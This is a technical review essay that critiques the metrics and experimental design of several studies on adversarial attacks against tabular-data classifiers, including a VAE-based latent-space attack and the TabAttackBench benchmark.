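The researchers z-scored the numeric columns, left yes/no columns as 0 and 1, and gave the categories in all other columns integer codes, which feed embeddings (a learned list of numbers for each category). They trained a multilayer perceptron, a soft decision tree and a TabTransformer on each table. They attacked 500 test rows from each table except German, where they used 152 because the table is small, and Covertype, where they used 497 (71 from each of the seven classes).

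FGSM and PGD both used a budget of ε = 0.5, and PGD took ten steps of 0.05. The paper describes this budget as 50% of the feature ranges, but on z-scored columns 0.5 is half a standard deviation. For the clerk in Adult, that is 6.8 years of age, 6.2 working hours a week and about $3,700 of capital gain. Half the range would be 36.5 years, 49 hours and $50,000. The calculations below assume half a standard deviation, because the paper states the preprocessing plainly and mentions the ranges only in passing.

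He, Stevens and colleagues chose the budget of 0.5 by grid search but don't say what they were maximising. If it was the attack success rate, nothing in the procedure favoured a budget small enough to keep rows plausible.

### The outlier rates

These are the outlier rates in per cent:

| Dataset | FGSM, perceptron | FGSM, soft tree | FGSM, TabTransformer | PGD, perceptron | PGD, soft tree | PGD, TabTransformer |
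|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 78.2 | 89.8 | 90.0 | 78.2 | 78.7 | 82.5 |
| Phishing | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| German | 78.0 | 88.1 | 25.6 | 21.3 | 66.0 | 20.9 |
| Electricity | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| PenDigits | 0 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Covertype | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 92.4 |

For the TabTransformer, the paper lists 0.03 for both attacks on PenDigits and 1.00 for FGSM on Covertype. Those entries don't match the IDSR values next to them, so the table above uses 0.3 and 100, which match.

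Both attacks had success rates between 54.6% and 100%. On Phishing, FGSM fooled the TabTransformer on 99.8% of rows, and the test flagged all the resulting rows as outliers.

The choice of model has little effect on the outlier rate on four of the tables, but a large effect on German. FGSM moves each column it can change by exactly 0.5 whichever model it attacks, so its steps all have about the same length. The models differ only in the signs of their gradients and in which rows they misclassify, yet the outlier rate on German ranged from 25.6% for the TabTransformer to 88.1% for the soft tree. The choice of attack matters about as much. Against the perceptron on German, the rate was 78.0% for FGSM and 21.3% for PGD, probably because PGD doesn't have to use the whole budget in every column. An outlier rate for FGSM on German therefore needs to be reported with the name of the model, and a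 general statement about attacks with a budget of 0.5 on German would have to give a range of 20.9% to 88.1%.

He, Stevens and colleagues did not test what causes the differences between tables, so any explanation is an inference from six cases. The most obvious one is column type. The two tables with rates near zero are almost entirely numeric, while the two with rates near 100% have dozens of yes/no columns, many of which are 0 in nearly every row. Covertype uses 40 such columns to record which of 40 soil types a row has. A step of 0.5 is large in a column like this, as calculated earlier. Adult and German mix both types, and their rates are mostly in between.

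The number of columns is a weaker explanation. Phishing and Covertype are the widest tables, but Adult has fewer columns than PenDigits and a far higher outlier rate. If the columns were uncorrelated and Gaussian, a step of this size would give an outlier rate of about 13% on a table as narrow as Electricity, where the observed rate was 0%, and well under half on Phishing's 57 numeric columns, where the observed rate was 100%.

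The length of the latent code varies along with the column types, and the length matters because the researchers measured the Mahalanobis distance on the code. All three tables with a 16-number code have outlier rates of at least 78%. The three with an 8-number code are German and the two tables with rates near zero. Six tables are too few to separate the effect of column types from that of code length.

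It is also unclear whether FGSM changed the categories. Zhou, Yan and colleagues (2026) note in *Ripple Perturbations Through Structure* that a model has no gradient for a column if it looks up the column's embedding by integer code, and their attack replaces the lookup with a weighted average of embeddings. He, Stevens and colleagues mention rounding discrete columns after an attack, but they don't explain how FGSM gets a gradient for those columns. If it gets none, it changed only the four numeric columns in Adult and perhaps the one yes/no column. Four uncorrelated Gaussian columns would give an outlier rate of roughly 10%, far below the reported 78% to 90%. Skewed columns could account for part of the gap. Most people in Adult have no capital gain, and unless the attack clips its results, a step of 0.5 gives such a person a gain of about $3,700 or minus $3,700.

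The zeros for Electricity also depend on the study's design. TabAttackBench, by He, Ouyang and colleagues, uses different scaling and measures distance on the columns, and it reports different rates for the same dataset.

### Changing the code instead of the columns

The proposed remedy uses a variational autoencoder (VAE), a pair of neural networks trained together. The encoder compresses a row into a short list of numbers, the latent code, and the decoder rebuilds the row from it. During training, the encoder gives a mean and a spread for each number in the code, and the decoder rebuilds the row from a random draw, so nearby codes must decode to similar rows. Another term in the loss, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, pulls the draws towards a standard bell curve, which discourages large gaps between the codes of different rows.

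The version by He, Stevens and colleagues handles both numeric and categorical columns by placing an embedding of each category next to the numeric values and using a separate reconstruction loss for each type. It also has a classification loss, which favors codes that make the row's class easy to predict. The researchers tested the effect of this loss by training classifiers on reconstructed rows and comparing their accuracy with that of classifiers trained on the original rows. On PenDigits, accuracy fell by 2.5 percentage points without the classification loss and by 0.6 with it. The gains on the other five datasets were similar or smaller.

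The attack begins by encoding a row x as z. It adds a perturbation δ to the code, starting from zero, and decodes the sum into a candidate row x̃. Gradient descent then adjusts δ to minimise

λ · max(f_y(x̃) − max f_i(x̃) + κ, 0) + ‖δ‖²

Here f_y is the model's score for the correct class and max f_i is its highest score for any other class. The first term is positive while the correct class scores highest, and with κ = 0 it becomes zero once another class scores at least as high. The second term keeps the change to the latent code small. The search stops after 300 steps, or earlier if δ has almost stopped changing. This is the Carlini–Wagner attack applied in latent space, and like the original it has no fixed budget.

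The earlier example of height and arm span shows why decoded rows should resemble real ones. Suppose a code contains one number for body size. The decoder has learned to produce both measurements from it, so raising the number makes the person taller and the arm span wider. Changing that number can't raise one measurement and lower the other, which an input-space attack can do freely. The decoder can also pick a single category, giving the clerk one job instead of nine-tenths of one and a tenth of another.

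He, Stevens and colleagues overstate the case when they call this a probabilistic guarantee that the decoded rows stay where the data are dense. The Kullback–Leibler term has a weight of only 0.0001 to 0.01, so it may not keep the distribution of codes very close to a bell curve. The attack can also move a code anywhere if the gain in misclassification outweighs the distance penalty. A code halfway between two clusters may decode to a row in the empty space between them.

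They considered replacing the autoencoder with a generative adversarial network (GAN), in which one network generates rows and another is trained to distinguish them from real ones. On Adult, the GAN reconstructed only 11.6% of categories correctly, compared with 98.6% for the autoencoder. An ordinary GAN has no encoder to find the code of a given row, so the researchers compared only reconstruction and ran no GAN-based attack.

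### Gains and losses

IDSR is the attack success rate multiplied by one minus the outlier rate. An attack that fools the model on 80% of rows and has an outlier rate of 25% scores 60%. In the table below, each cell gives the perceptron, the soft tree and the TabTransformer in that order, in per cent:

| Dataset | Outlier rate, VAE attack | IDSR, VAE attack | IDSR, better of FGSM and PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
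| Adult | 16.5 / 11.3 / 9.0 | 42.6 / 43.8 / 26.4 | 20.8 / 17.4 / 13.4 |
| Phishing | 17.8 / 8.1 / 16.9 | 80.6 / 68.4 / 80.6 | 0 / 0 / 0 |
| German | 0 / 0 / 5.0 | 9.4 / 11.1 / 12.8 | 70.4 / 32.5 / 69.4 |
| Electricity | 3.0 / 4.5 / 2.2 | 77.8 / 84.8 / 81.0 | 62.6 / 61.8 / 61.8 |
| PenDigits | 5.5 / 4.5 / 8.6 | 85.8 / 51.4 / 89.0 | 85.0 / 84.8 / 73.8 |
| Covertype | 36.1 / 32.9 / 26.6 | 56.7 / 62.4 / 72.6 | 0 / 0 / 6.8 |

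The VAE attack has the higher IDSR in 14 of the 18 pairs of table and model. Its lead against the perceptron on PenDigits is four rows out of 500. Its leads on Phishing and Covertype are much larger because FGSM and PGD score at or near zero there.

On Electricity and PenDigits, FGSM and PGD had outlier rates of 0% to 0.5%, while the VAE attack had rates of 2.2% to 8.6%. These figures contradict the paper's statement that latent-space attacks had lower outlier rates on all datasets. Despite its higher outlier rate, the VAE attack does better on Electricity because it fools the models more often.

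The researchers also adapted two latent-space attacks from work on images. DeltaZ multiplies each number in the latent code by a separate factor and works only with two classes. It beat the new attack on Adult for two of the three models, with an IDSR of 50.0% against 42.6% on the perceptron. PGD-VAE runs PGD on the latent code, with the same ε of 0.5 and the same ten steps as ordinary PGD. According to He, Stevens and colleagues, their own attack always has the best or second-best IDSR among the latent-space methods. That ranking is guaranteed on PenDigits and Covertype, which have more than two classes, because only two latent-space methods were compared there.

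PGD-VAE is the most informative comparison in the study because it uses the same autoencoder as the new attack but has a fixed budget. Its outlier rates on Adult were 79.4%, 73.6% and 50.9%, about as high as FGSM's on the perceptron and somewhat lower on the other two models. The new attack's rates were 9.0% to 16.5%, so most of the improvement on Adult seems to come from keeping the step short. A step of 0.5 in each of the code's 16 numbers has a length of 2.0. In a test of different settings on Adult, the new attack's steps had an average length of 0.85 at λ = 1 and 0.45 at λ = 0.5.

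A fixed step in latent space can fail in the same way as a fixed step in the columns. If the encoder hardly uses one of the 16 latent numbers, that number barely varies between rows, and a change of 0.5 may be many standard deviations. PGD uses the sign of the gradient, so it moves that number as far as the others. The new attack should move it little, because moving it adds distance and barely changes the decoded row.

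The study doesn't include a minimal-change attack on the columns themselves, such as DeepFool or the original Carlini–Wagner attack, so it can't show how much of the advantage over FGSM and PGD comes from the autoencoder. Testing a smaller epsilon would also have been informative, because FGSM's IDSR on Phishing is zero at an epsilon of 0.5 but might be well above zero at 0.1.

### Why the attack failed on German

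On the German dataset, the VAE attack fooled the perceptron on 9.4% of rows, and PGD on 89.5%. None of the VAE attack's successful rows counted as an outlier, but there were only about 14 of them. Even if the true outlier rate were 19%, a sample of 14 would contain no outliers about one time in twenty.

He, Stevens and colleagues blame poor reconstruction, which they attribute to the table's small size. The autoencoder rebuilt 73.9% of German's categorical values correctly, compared with at least 95% on the other tables with categorical columns. German has 11 categorical columns, so a typical row had about three wrong categorical values before the attack changed anything. The numeric columns were also rebuilt poorly, with the rebuilt values accounting for 79% of their variance on German, compared with 97% on Adult.

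Poor reconstruction doesn't always lead to a low success rate. Phishing had the second-worst numeric reconstruction, at 83% of the variance, yet the attack fooled the perceptron on 98% of its rows. The attack may have done badly on German because the decoder can produce only a narrow range of typical applicants, few of whom the model would misclassify. PGD-VAE and DeltaZ also did badly on German, with success rates between 6.5% and 18.1%, which suggests that the problem lies in the shared autoencoder.

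Poor reconstruction can also inflate the attack success rate. If the rebuilt row differs enough from the original, the model may misclassify it even when δ is zero, and the formula would count that error as a successful attack. The natural control is to decode each row's unaltered code and count the model's mistakes. The study instead trains new classifiers on rebuilt rows. This measures how much class information survives, but new classifiers can adapt to systematic reconstruction errors that could still mislead the model under attack.

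Keeping rows plausible also meant changing more columns. On Adult, the attack altered 4.66 of the 12 columns on average. Penalizing the total size of the changes reduced this only to 4.55 at the strongest setting, while the success rate fell from 51% to 29%. Trying to undo individual changes after the attack without losing the misclassification reduced the number of changed columns for only one combination of dataset and model. If a code controls several related columns, changing just one of them may be difficult.

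### Two averages and one joint rate

IDSR is meant to give the share of attacked rows that both fool the model and pass the outlier test. The paper defines the outlier rate over all attacked rows, including those on which the attack failed. The product therefore equals that share only if the outlier test flags successful and failed rows equally often, apart from trivial cases such as an attack that never succeeds.

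Suppose an attack on 100 rows succeeds on 50, and the test flags 50. IDSR is then 0.5 × 0.5 = 25%. But the true share could be anything from 0% to 50%:

| Flagged among the 50 successes | Flagged among the 50 failures | IDSR | True joint share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0 | 25% | 0% |
| 25 | 25 | 25% | 25% |
| 0 | 50 | 25% | 50% |

Successful attacks could produce outliers more often or less often than failed ones. A longer step is more likely both to fool the model and to move the row away from the data. But with a minimal-change attack, the failures may be rows that the search moved far without reaching another class.

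The published outlier rates, however, don't fit the published definition. A rate over all 500 rows must be a multiple of 0.2%, and the VAE attack's 16.5% on Adult is not. It does fit a rate over successful attacks only. The attack fooled the perceptron on 255 of the 500 rows, and 42 out of 255 is 16.5%. The other 213 successes are 42.6% of the 500 rows, which is exactly the reported IDSR. The other rates for the tables with 500 rows fit the same pattern to within rounding, as do the rates for German, where 5.0% corresponds to one outlier among 20 successes.

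He, Stevens and colleagues therefore almost certainly computed the outlier rate among successful rows only. If so, their IDSR values are true joint shares, and the objection applies only to the formula printed in the paper, which gives a different quantity.

Outlier rates count only successful attacks, so each attack's rate is measured on a different set of rows. On Adult with the perceptron, FGSM's 78.2% is based on 479 rows and the VAE attack's 16.5% on 255. Those 255 are probably easier rows, close enough to the decision boundary for a short step to succeed. IDSR is the fairer comparison because it also counts failures against an attack. The VAE attack's IDSR is only about twice FGSM's, although FGSM's outlier rate is almost five times the VAE attack's.

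In their July 2025 preprint, He, Stevens and colleagues described IDSR differently, as the proportion of adversarial examples that remain statistically indistinguishable from the input distribution. That would be one minus the outlier rate, regardless of attack success. In the abstract of the journal version, they say that IDSR evaluates effectiveness and distributional alignment jointly, which is closer to the formula. Even so, a row that passes one outlier test at the 95% level isn't necessarily indistinguishable from real rows.

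### The distance and its limit

The formula in the paper's revised text still compares D, rather than D², with the chi-square quantile. This sets the limit on D at 26.3 instead of 5.1 for a 16-number code, and at 15.5 instead of 3.9 for an 8-number code.

This affects how to read every rate in the study. Across the rows used to estimate the centre and the covariance, D² averages the number of dimensions, whatever the distribution of the data. With 16 dimensions, at most 2.3% of those rows can have a distance D above 26.3, because a larger share would push the average of D² over 16. If the code follows the printed rule, clean rows like those in the training data should almost never count as outliers, and 16.5% for the VAE attack on Adult is a marked increase. With the correct limit, the same argument allows a clean outlier rate of up to 61%, so 16.5% might be no increase at all. The clean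 rate is needed to distinguish the two cases, but the paper reports results only for attacked rows.

The zeros for Electricity may be due to a lenient limit. FGSM fooled the perceptron on 298 rows there, and the test flagged none of them. If the test flagged 5% of ordinary rows and the attack made no difference, the chance of seeing no outliers among 298 rows would be about 2 in 10 million. But the latent codes may be far from Gaussian, or the attack may move rows towards the centre, and either could also explain the zeros. He, Stevens and colleagues have released their code, and the line that compares the distance with the quantile should show which limit they applied.

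### A test inside the attack's own autoencoder

The most serious weakness of the comparison is that the same autoencoder produces the favoured attack and defines the outlier test. The attack minimises the length of its step in latent space, and the test measures distance in latent space. The two measures differ, but a step that is short by one measure will usually be short by the other. FGSM and PGD were not designed to keep latent distance small.

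The formula also scores the two kinds of attack at different points. For the VAE attack, it uses z + δ, the code before decoding. The model under attack receives the decoded row, so if the decoder turns an ordinary code into a strange row, the score doesn't reflect it. The formula doesn't cover FGSM rows, which have no δ in latent space. The natural solution is to pass the finished row through the encoder and measure the distance of the resulting code, but FGSM's score then depends on how the encoder maps a row unlike any in its training data.

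That reaction could make the outlier rate too low or too high. In the height and arm span example, where the correlation is 0.95, an attack that raises one z-score by 0.5 and lowers the other by 0.5 produces a clear outlier in the original columns. An encoder that stores only the average of the two z-scores would give the row the same code as before, because the average hasn't changed. This could contribute to the low rates on PenDigits, where the autoencoder compresses 16 columns into 8 numbers. A neural network may also respond erratically to unfamiliar rows and give them extreme codes, which could help explain the 100% rates on Phishing and Covertype.

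A partial remedy would be to decode the altered code into a row, encode that row again and measure the distance of the new code, so that all attacks pass through the encoder as finished rows. But the measurement would still depend on the favoured attack's own encoder. A detector trained separately on the original columns, such as an isolation forest, would remove that dependence.

Zhou and colleagues raise an objection that would remain even with an independent distance. They count this attack among the generative approaches that learn which columns occur together but not which column determines which. For example, income determines a person's tax bracket, not the other way around. In their view, such attacks can produce rows that are statistically likely but inconsistent in meaning. The Mahalanobis distance can't detect a mistake about direction because its covariance matrix has the same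 value for income and tax bracket in either order.

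## TabAttackBench: five attacks, four models and eleven datasets

In TabAttackBench, He and colleagues tested two attacks that change the columns themselves as little as possible (DeepFool and Carlini–Wagner) and three with a fixed budget (FGSM, BIM and PGD). The comparison of latent-space and input-space attacks had included none of the first kind. The fixed-budget attacks usually had much higher outlier rates. In a few cases an attack left the rows unchanged, so its outlier rate is the rate for clean data, though the paper doesn't present it as one.

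Of the eleven datasets, Adult, Electricity and COMPAS mix numeric and categorical features, and the other eight are purely numeric. These eight include BreastCancer, with 569 rows; Higgs, with a million rows of particle-physics data; and jm1, which holds measurements of software modules for predicting defects. The remaining five are house_16H (housing), phoneme (speech sounds), MiniBooNE (particle physics) and two wine datasets, one for reds and one for whites.

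After min-max scaling and one-hot encoding, He and colleagues trained logistic regression, a multilayer perceptron, TabTransformer and FT-Transformer on 70% of each table and attacked the 20% set aside for testing. Accuracy before the attacks ranged from 64% to 97%. Random noise served as a control.

### How 0.3 became the budget

He et al. tried budgets from 0.01 to 1. For every combination of dataset, model and attack, they looked for the budget at which the success rate stops rising. They then used the most common of these values as the standard setting, which was 0.3 for FGSM, BIM and PGD.

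This procedure favours large steps because it takes no account of plausibility. FGSM's success levelled off at a budget of 0.3 in 23 of the 44 combinations of dataset and model, at 0.1 or less in 14, and above 0.3 in seven. In those 14, the standard budget of 0.3 is at least three times what the attack needed. The list of budgets also jumps from 0.1 to 0.3, so an attack that needs 0.12 runs at 0.3. Success keeps rising until the budget is large enough for the most resistant rows, which is more than most rows need.

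A larger budget doesn't guarantee more success. Against FT-Transformer on house_16H, BIM succeeded most often with a budget of 0.1. At 0.3 it succeeded on only 74% of rows, and the test flagged almost all of those. He and colleagues traced such drops to BIM's step size, which grows with the budget, and found that taking more, smaller steps removed them.

DeepFool and Carlini–Wagner also have a standard setting of 1, presumably a ceiling on the l2 length of the change. Such a ceiling would rule out a complete change of category, which has a length of 1.41, and may be why DeepFool's success rate against the perceptron on Adult was only 41%.

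### Two sets of outlier rates

According to the paper, its comparisons use the standard settings, but the ranges in its text fit the separately chosen budgets. On house_16H, for example, the text gives average l2 distances of 0.29 to 0.36 for the fixed-budget attacks on the perceptron and FT-Transformer, while the full results table, which uses a budget of 0.3 throughout, gives 0.69 to 1.01. The budget chosen separately for those two models was 0.1, which explains the shorter distances in the text.

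The two sets differ noticeably on some tables. These are the outlier rates in per cent, with the lowest and highest across the four models:

| Dataset | FGSM, BIM and PGD, separate budgets | FGSM, BIM and PGD, ε = 0.3 | Carlini–Wagner | DeepFool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | near 100 | 39–100 | 14–16 | 20–57 |
| Electricity | 60–88 | 64–100 | 2–10 | 12–39 |
| COMPAS | 100 | 99–100 | 6–9 | 24–51 |
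| Higgs | 63–100 | 100 | 22–25 | 12–15 |
| house_16H | near 100 | 100 | 37–65 | 38–74 |
| jm1 | 100 | 100 | 16–78 | 52–83 |

The last two columns use the standard setting of 1. The ranges in the text are mostly close to the values in these columns, but for Carlini–Wagner on Adult the range in the text is 14% to 34%.

In He and colleagues' preprint, the fixed-budget attacks had outlier rates of 98% to 100% on white wine, and BIM's rate was as low as 82% on red wine. Rates varied most on Phoneme, from 100% against logistic regression to 11% for BIM against TabTransformer. DeepFool and Carlini–Wagner had rates of 30% to 73% on white wine and 67% to 93% on BreastCancer.

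He and colleagues suggest that BreastCancer's rows form such a compact cluster that even small changes take them out of it. That may be part of the explanation, since the table's 30 columns include the radius, perimeter and area of cell nuclei, which nearly determine one another, and changing them out of proportion makes a row unusual. But the changes weren't especially small. Against logistic regression, Carlini–Wagner moved BreastCancer rows by an average of 0.42, compared with 0.06 on Higgs.

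### Rows that the attack never changed

Carlini–Wagner changed no columns when it attacked logistic regression on jm1 and phoneme. Its outlier rate in these cases is therefore the rate for unaltered rows, and on jm1 it is 15.51%. (The full results table lists 99.9% of jm1's values as altered, but with an average distance of 0.0000, so the differences are probably rounding residue from the attack's calculations.)

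Given that number, the code must measure distance from the centre of the data, as the paper's text describes, rather than from the original row, as in its formula for the outlier rate. Unaltered rows are at distance zero from themselves, so the formula would have flagged none of them.

The 15.51% figure also indicates that the outlier rate leaves out failed attacks but includes rows that the model already got wrong. No whole number of the 2,177 test rows gives 15.51%, but 65 out of 419 does, and 419 is the number of rows that logistic regression misclassified without any attack. The paper gives Carlini–Wagner a success rate of 19.25% here, which equals the model's error rate. DeepFool's figures are consistent with this, with 386 outliers among 748 misclassified rows.

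Among the jm1 rows that logistic regression misclassifies, the clean outlier rate is therefore about 16%, three times the nominal 5%. The rate for the whole table could differ, because misclassified rows aren't a random sample. On Adult, Carlini–Wagner's changes to the perceptron's rows also averaged 0.0000, and its outlier rate was 16%. This is weaker evidence, because the attack's 24% success rate exceeded the model's 17% error rate, but it suggests a similar baseline.

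Including rows that the model already misclassified lowers the outlier rates of minimal-change attacks, because those rows need no change. DeepFool's outlier rate against logistic regression on jm1 is 52%, but the model had already misclassified 419 of the 748 rows behind that rate. If DeepFool left those 419 rows unchanged, they account for 65 of its 386 outliers, and the other 321 come from the 329 rows on which it fooled the model, a rate of 98%.

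The rates for the other three models on jm1 look similar. Each model misclassified about 19% of the rows before the attack. If 16% of those rows and all of the altered rows were outliers, the overall rate would be 84%, close to DeepFool's reported rates of 81% to 83%. So on this table, the smallest change DeepFool could find nearly always made a row an outlier.

A similar correction for logistic regression on COMPAS, where the clean outlier rate is 8%, raises DeepFool's outlier rate from 45% to about 64%. Carlini–Wagner's 8% rate on the same model is very weak evidence about the attack, because the model had already misclassified about 1,114 of the 1,180 rows before they were attacked.

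On Electricity, the minimal-change attacks still have lower outlier rates after the correction. Carlini–Wagner had a success rate of at least 98% against every model, and its highest outlier rate was 10%. Even if every outlier were a row that the attack had altered, the outlier rate among altered rows would be below 14%. FGSM's outlier rates at a budget of 0.3 were 64% to 100%.

### The norm or the budget?

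TabAttackBench describes the contrast as one between l-infinity and l2 attacks. But all its l-infinity attacks use a fixed budget and all its l2 attacks search for a small change, so the benchmark varies the norm and the stopping rule together.

Changing many columns and continuing past the decision boundary could each plausibly produce outliers. The l-infinity norm limits only the largest change to any column, so an attack with no other limit can change every column without exceeding its budget. On the numeric tables, FGSM, BIM and PGD changed 80% to 100% of the columns. DeepFool, which barely changes columns with little influence, usually changed between 17% and 80% of them. An attack with a fixed budget also keeps changing a row after the row has crossed the decision boundary.

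For logistic regression, it's possible to calculate how much of the extra distance could come from the norm. Suppose an attack has to shift the model's score by s. The shortest l2 step that does this has length s/‖w‖₂, where ‖w‖₂ is the l2 norm of the weights. The smallest sufficient l-infinity budget is s/‖w‖₁, where ‖w‖₁ is the sum of the weights' absolute values. If all d columns move by that budget, the l2 length of the step is √d · s/‖w‖₁. The l-infinity step is therefore longer by a factor of

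√d · ‖w‖₂ / ‖w‖₁

This factor is 1 if all the weights have the same size and √d if only one weight is nonzero. Higgs has 28 columns, so the norm can lengthen the step by a factor of at most 5.3.

The actual difference was far larger. With a budget of 0.3, FGSM moved Higgs rows an average of 1.29, about 90 times as far as DeepFool's 0.014. Dividing by 5.3 leaves a factor of 17 that isn't due to the norm. DeepFool's average may include zeros for the 36% of rows that the model misclassified from the start, which would reduce the factor to about 11. Either way, most of the extra distance comes from a budget much bigger than the typical row needed.

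Outlier rates also rise with the budget when the attack, the norm and the model stay the same:

| Dataset, model and attack | Smaller budget | Outlier rate | Larger budget | Outlier rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Higgs, FT-Transformer, BIM | 0.07 | 63% | 0.3 | 100% |
| Higgs, FT-Transformer, PGD | 0.07 | 67% | 0.3 | 100% |
| Electricity, TabTransformer, FGSM | 0.1 | 88% | 0.3 | 100% |
| Adult, perceptron, PGD | 0.3 | 39% | 1 | near 100% |

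Random noise, used as a control, turned practically all Higgs rows into outliers at an average length of 0.82. Because the noise uses no gradient, it is not aimed in harmful directions, so the length of the perturbation is enough to produce outliers on this dataset.

Even with the smaller budgets, most combinations on Higgs still had an outlier rate of 100%. The direction of a step also matters, and can evidently outweigh a moderate difference in length. When the two minimal-change attacks targeted logistic regression on Electricity, Carlini–Wagner moved rows further than DeepFool (0.17 against 0.10) but had an outlier rate of 5% against DeepFool's 39%.

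Testing PGD with a fixed l2 budget and FGSM with the smallest budget that works for each row would separate the explanations. Without these two attacks, the benchmark supports a claim about FGSM, BIM and PGD at the budgets He and colleagues chose, and a weaker claim about the l-infinity norm in general.

The separately chosen budgets also affect comparisons between attacks of the same kind. On BreastCancer with FT-Transformer, PGD moved rows by 2.11 and BIM by 0.34. The preprint attributes this sixfold difference to PGD's optimisation. But PGD's budget was 1 and BIM's was 0.1, so we would expect a large difference.

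### Why PGD changes half of the category columns

On the datasets with categorical columns, FGSM and BIM changed almost none of those columns when attacking the perceptron and the transformers. PGD changed about half of them, whichever model it attacked. He and colleagues conclude that FGSM and BIM favour numeric columns and that PGD's projection step is uniquely suited to one-hot columns.

A simpler explanation is that any category column FGSM didn't move probably had a gradient of zero, for instance because the model turns the column back into a category before using it. FGSM moves a column by the full budget however small its nonzero gradient is, so it doesn't move numeric columns further than category columns. PGD starts from a random point, which shifts every column up or down by up to 0.3. Values must stay between 0 and 1, so half of the random shifts to a 0 or a 1 have no effect. The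 other half remain because later steps don't change a column whose gradient is zero.

The distances also suggest that PGD's changes to categories are leftover noise. Adult has 99 category columns. If half of them shift by a random amount between 0 and 0.3, and the numeric columns move as they do under FGSM, the average l2 distance should be about 1.37, which is close to the 1.33 reported for PGD against the perceptron.

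The Gaussian noise control also suggests how the test handles one-hot columns, whose covariance matrix has no inverse. After noise is added, the columns for a category almost never add up to 1, and a test with a tiny ridge term would have flagged nearly every such row. But on Adult the outlier rate was only 20% to 23% for the noise, which also altered about half of the columns, compared with 39% for PGD against the perceptron. The software probably uses a pseudo-inverse or a method with a similar effect. If so, Adult's outlier rates largely fail to reflect invalid category values.

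### Differences between models

In TabAttackBench, logistic regression generally has the highest outlier rates under the fixed-budget attacks, and transformers sometimes have much lower ones. The clearest example is the Phoneme dataset, where the rate is 100% for logistic regression but 11% for BIM against TabTransformer. On Higgs, these attacks have outlier rates of 100% against every model, except for BIM and PGD against FT-Transformer.

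The pattern is weaker when all models are compared at the same budget. On phoneme, the budget for logistic regression was 0.5 or 1, while BIM's budget against TabTransformer was 0.3. On Higgs, FT-Transformer's advantage disappears at 0.3. On COMPAS, house_16H and jm1, all four models have rates of 99% to 100% at that budget, too close to the maximum to show differences between them.

Adult and Electricity do leave room, and they point in opposite directions. Here are FGSM's outlier rates at 0.3, in per cent:

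| Dataset | Logistic regression | Perceptron | TabTransformer | FT-Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 100 | 73 | 100 | 97 |
| Electricity | 64 | 78 | 100 | 95 |

TabTransformer has an outlier rate of 100% on both Adult and Electricity. Logistic regression also reaches 100% on Adult but has the lowest rate on Electricity. Its rate on Adult may be high partly because its category columns do have gradients. FGSM changed about 45 of the 105 columns for logistic regression, but only about five for each of the other models.

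The low outlier rates for BIM may be due more to how BIM works than to the transformers. BIM doesn't use its whole budget in columns where the gradient changes sign between steps. Against TabTransformer on jm1, BIM moved rows by an average of 0.36, while FGSM moved them by 0.96 with the same budget. A model with a more irregular gradient could therefore have a lower outlier rate because BIM moved the rows less.

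### Four measures of a change

The outlier rate is one of four measures that the group uses for how noticeable an attack is. They come from the earlier study of imperceptibility, which He and colleagues published in *Intelligent Systems with Applications* in March 2025:

- Proximity is the distance between the altered row and the original, usually in the l2 norm.
- Sparsity is the number of columns that changed.
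- Deviation is a Mahalanobis distance, meant to show how far the altered row departs from the data's distribution.
- Sensitivity is the total change to the numeric columns in standard deviations, so a change to a narrow column counts for more.

TabAttackBench combines the four measures into a single score, their harmonic mean, with lower scores for less noticeable attacks. Low values strongly influence a harmonic mean, so one very good value can hide a bad one. The preprint recommends the harmonic mean for this same sensitivity to low values, on the grounds that it reveals a deficiency in any one measure. On jm1 against TabTransformer, Carlini–Wagner has an outlier rate of 78% and a score of 0.017, while FGSM has 100% and 0.17. Carlini–Wagner's score is a tenth of FGSM's mainly because its steps are short.

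The benchmark's sensitivity values are also hard to compare across models when the perturbation budgets differ. He et al. contrast 0.13 for logistic regression with 3.37 for TabTransformer, both under FGSM on Adult, and conclude that complex architectures can magnify changes to narrow columns. However, the budget was 0.3 for logistic regression and 1 for TabTransformer. At a budget of 0.3, TabTransformer's value is 1.04.

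Even that difference is suspicious, because FGSM moves the same numeric columns by the same amount in both cases. Multiplying each value by the number of altered columns gives about 6.0 for logistic regression and 5.4 for TabTransformer, so the published values are probably averages over all altered columns rather than the sums in the formula. Averaging would make an attack that also alters dozens of category columns appear to change the numeric ones less.

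### The earlier study and the trade-off with success

In the earlier study, He and colleagues attacked logistic regression, a linear support vector classifier (which, like logistic regression, has a straight decision boundary) and a perceptron on five datasets: Adult, German, COMPAS, BreastCancer and Diabetes. They used FGSM and PGD with a budget of 0.3, DeepFool and Carlini–Wagner, and also ran LowProFool on the two numeric datasets.

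TabAttackBench measures deviation from the original row and sets no threshold, so it has no outlier rates. The reported deviations also can't be Mahalanobis distances as the formula defines them. For FGSM against logistic regression on Adult, the average sensitivity is 2.49 over four numeric columns, so the column that moved most shifted by at least 0.62 standard deviations on average. A Mahalanobis distance is never smaller than the largest single-column shift in standard deviations, so the average distance should be at least 0.62, but the reported average is 0.079. If the error is a constant factor, comparisons within a table are still valid.

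In those comparisons, DeepFool, a minimal-change attack, has higher deviation than FGSM in seven of the 15 combinations of table and model, although the paper's summary says that FGSM and PGD consistently have higher deviation than minimal-change attacks. On Adult against the perceptron, the deviation is 0.286 for DeepFool and 0.078 for FGSM. DeepFool's average l2 distance is also greater, at 0.96 compared with 0.57.

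This is odd because DeepFool looks for the smallest change. Rounding may be responsible, since it erases FGSM's small shifts in category columns but keeps a category that DeepFool has switched. DeepFool also had no distance limit in this study. TabAttackBench did set one, which may partly explain DeepFool's better results there.

He and colleagues also report a trade-off between success and imperceptibility. For DeepFool, Carlini–Wagner and LowProFool, successful attacks generally had larger distances, deviations and sensitivities than unsuccessful ones. For FGSM and PGD, this held for deviation and sensitivity on COMPAS and Diabetes.

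Some attack success rates closely match the model's accuracy, which is a problem for the comparison. Against the support vector classifier on COMPAS, FGSM, PGD and DeepFool all succeeded on exactly 79.76% of rows, and the model's accuracy was 79.97%. The other tables show similar matches. This would happen if the attacks reversed the model's answer on every row, right or wrong, because a row that the model had misclassified would then become correct and count as a failure.

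If so, the model had misclassified most of the "unsuccessful" rows before the attack. Such rows tend to lie near the decision boundary, where a small change is enough to change the prediction. The successful attacks would have larger distances because they started from different rows, even if no attack had to give up plausibility to succeed.

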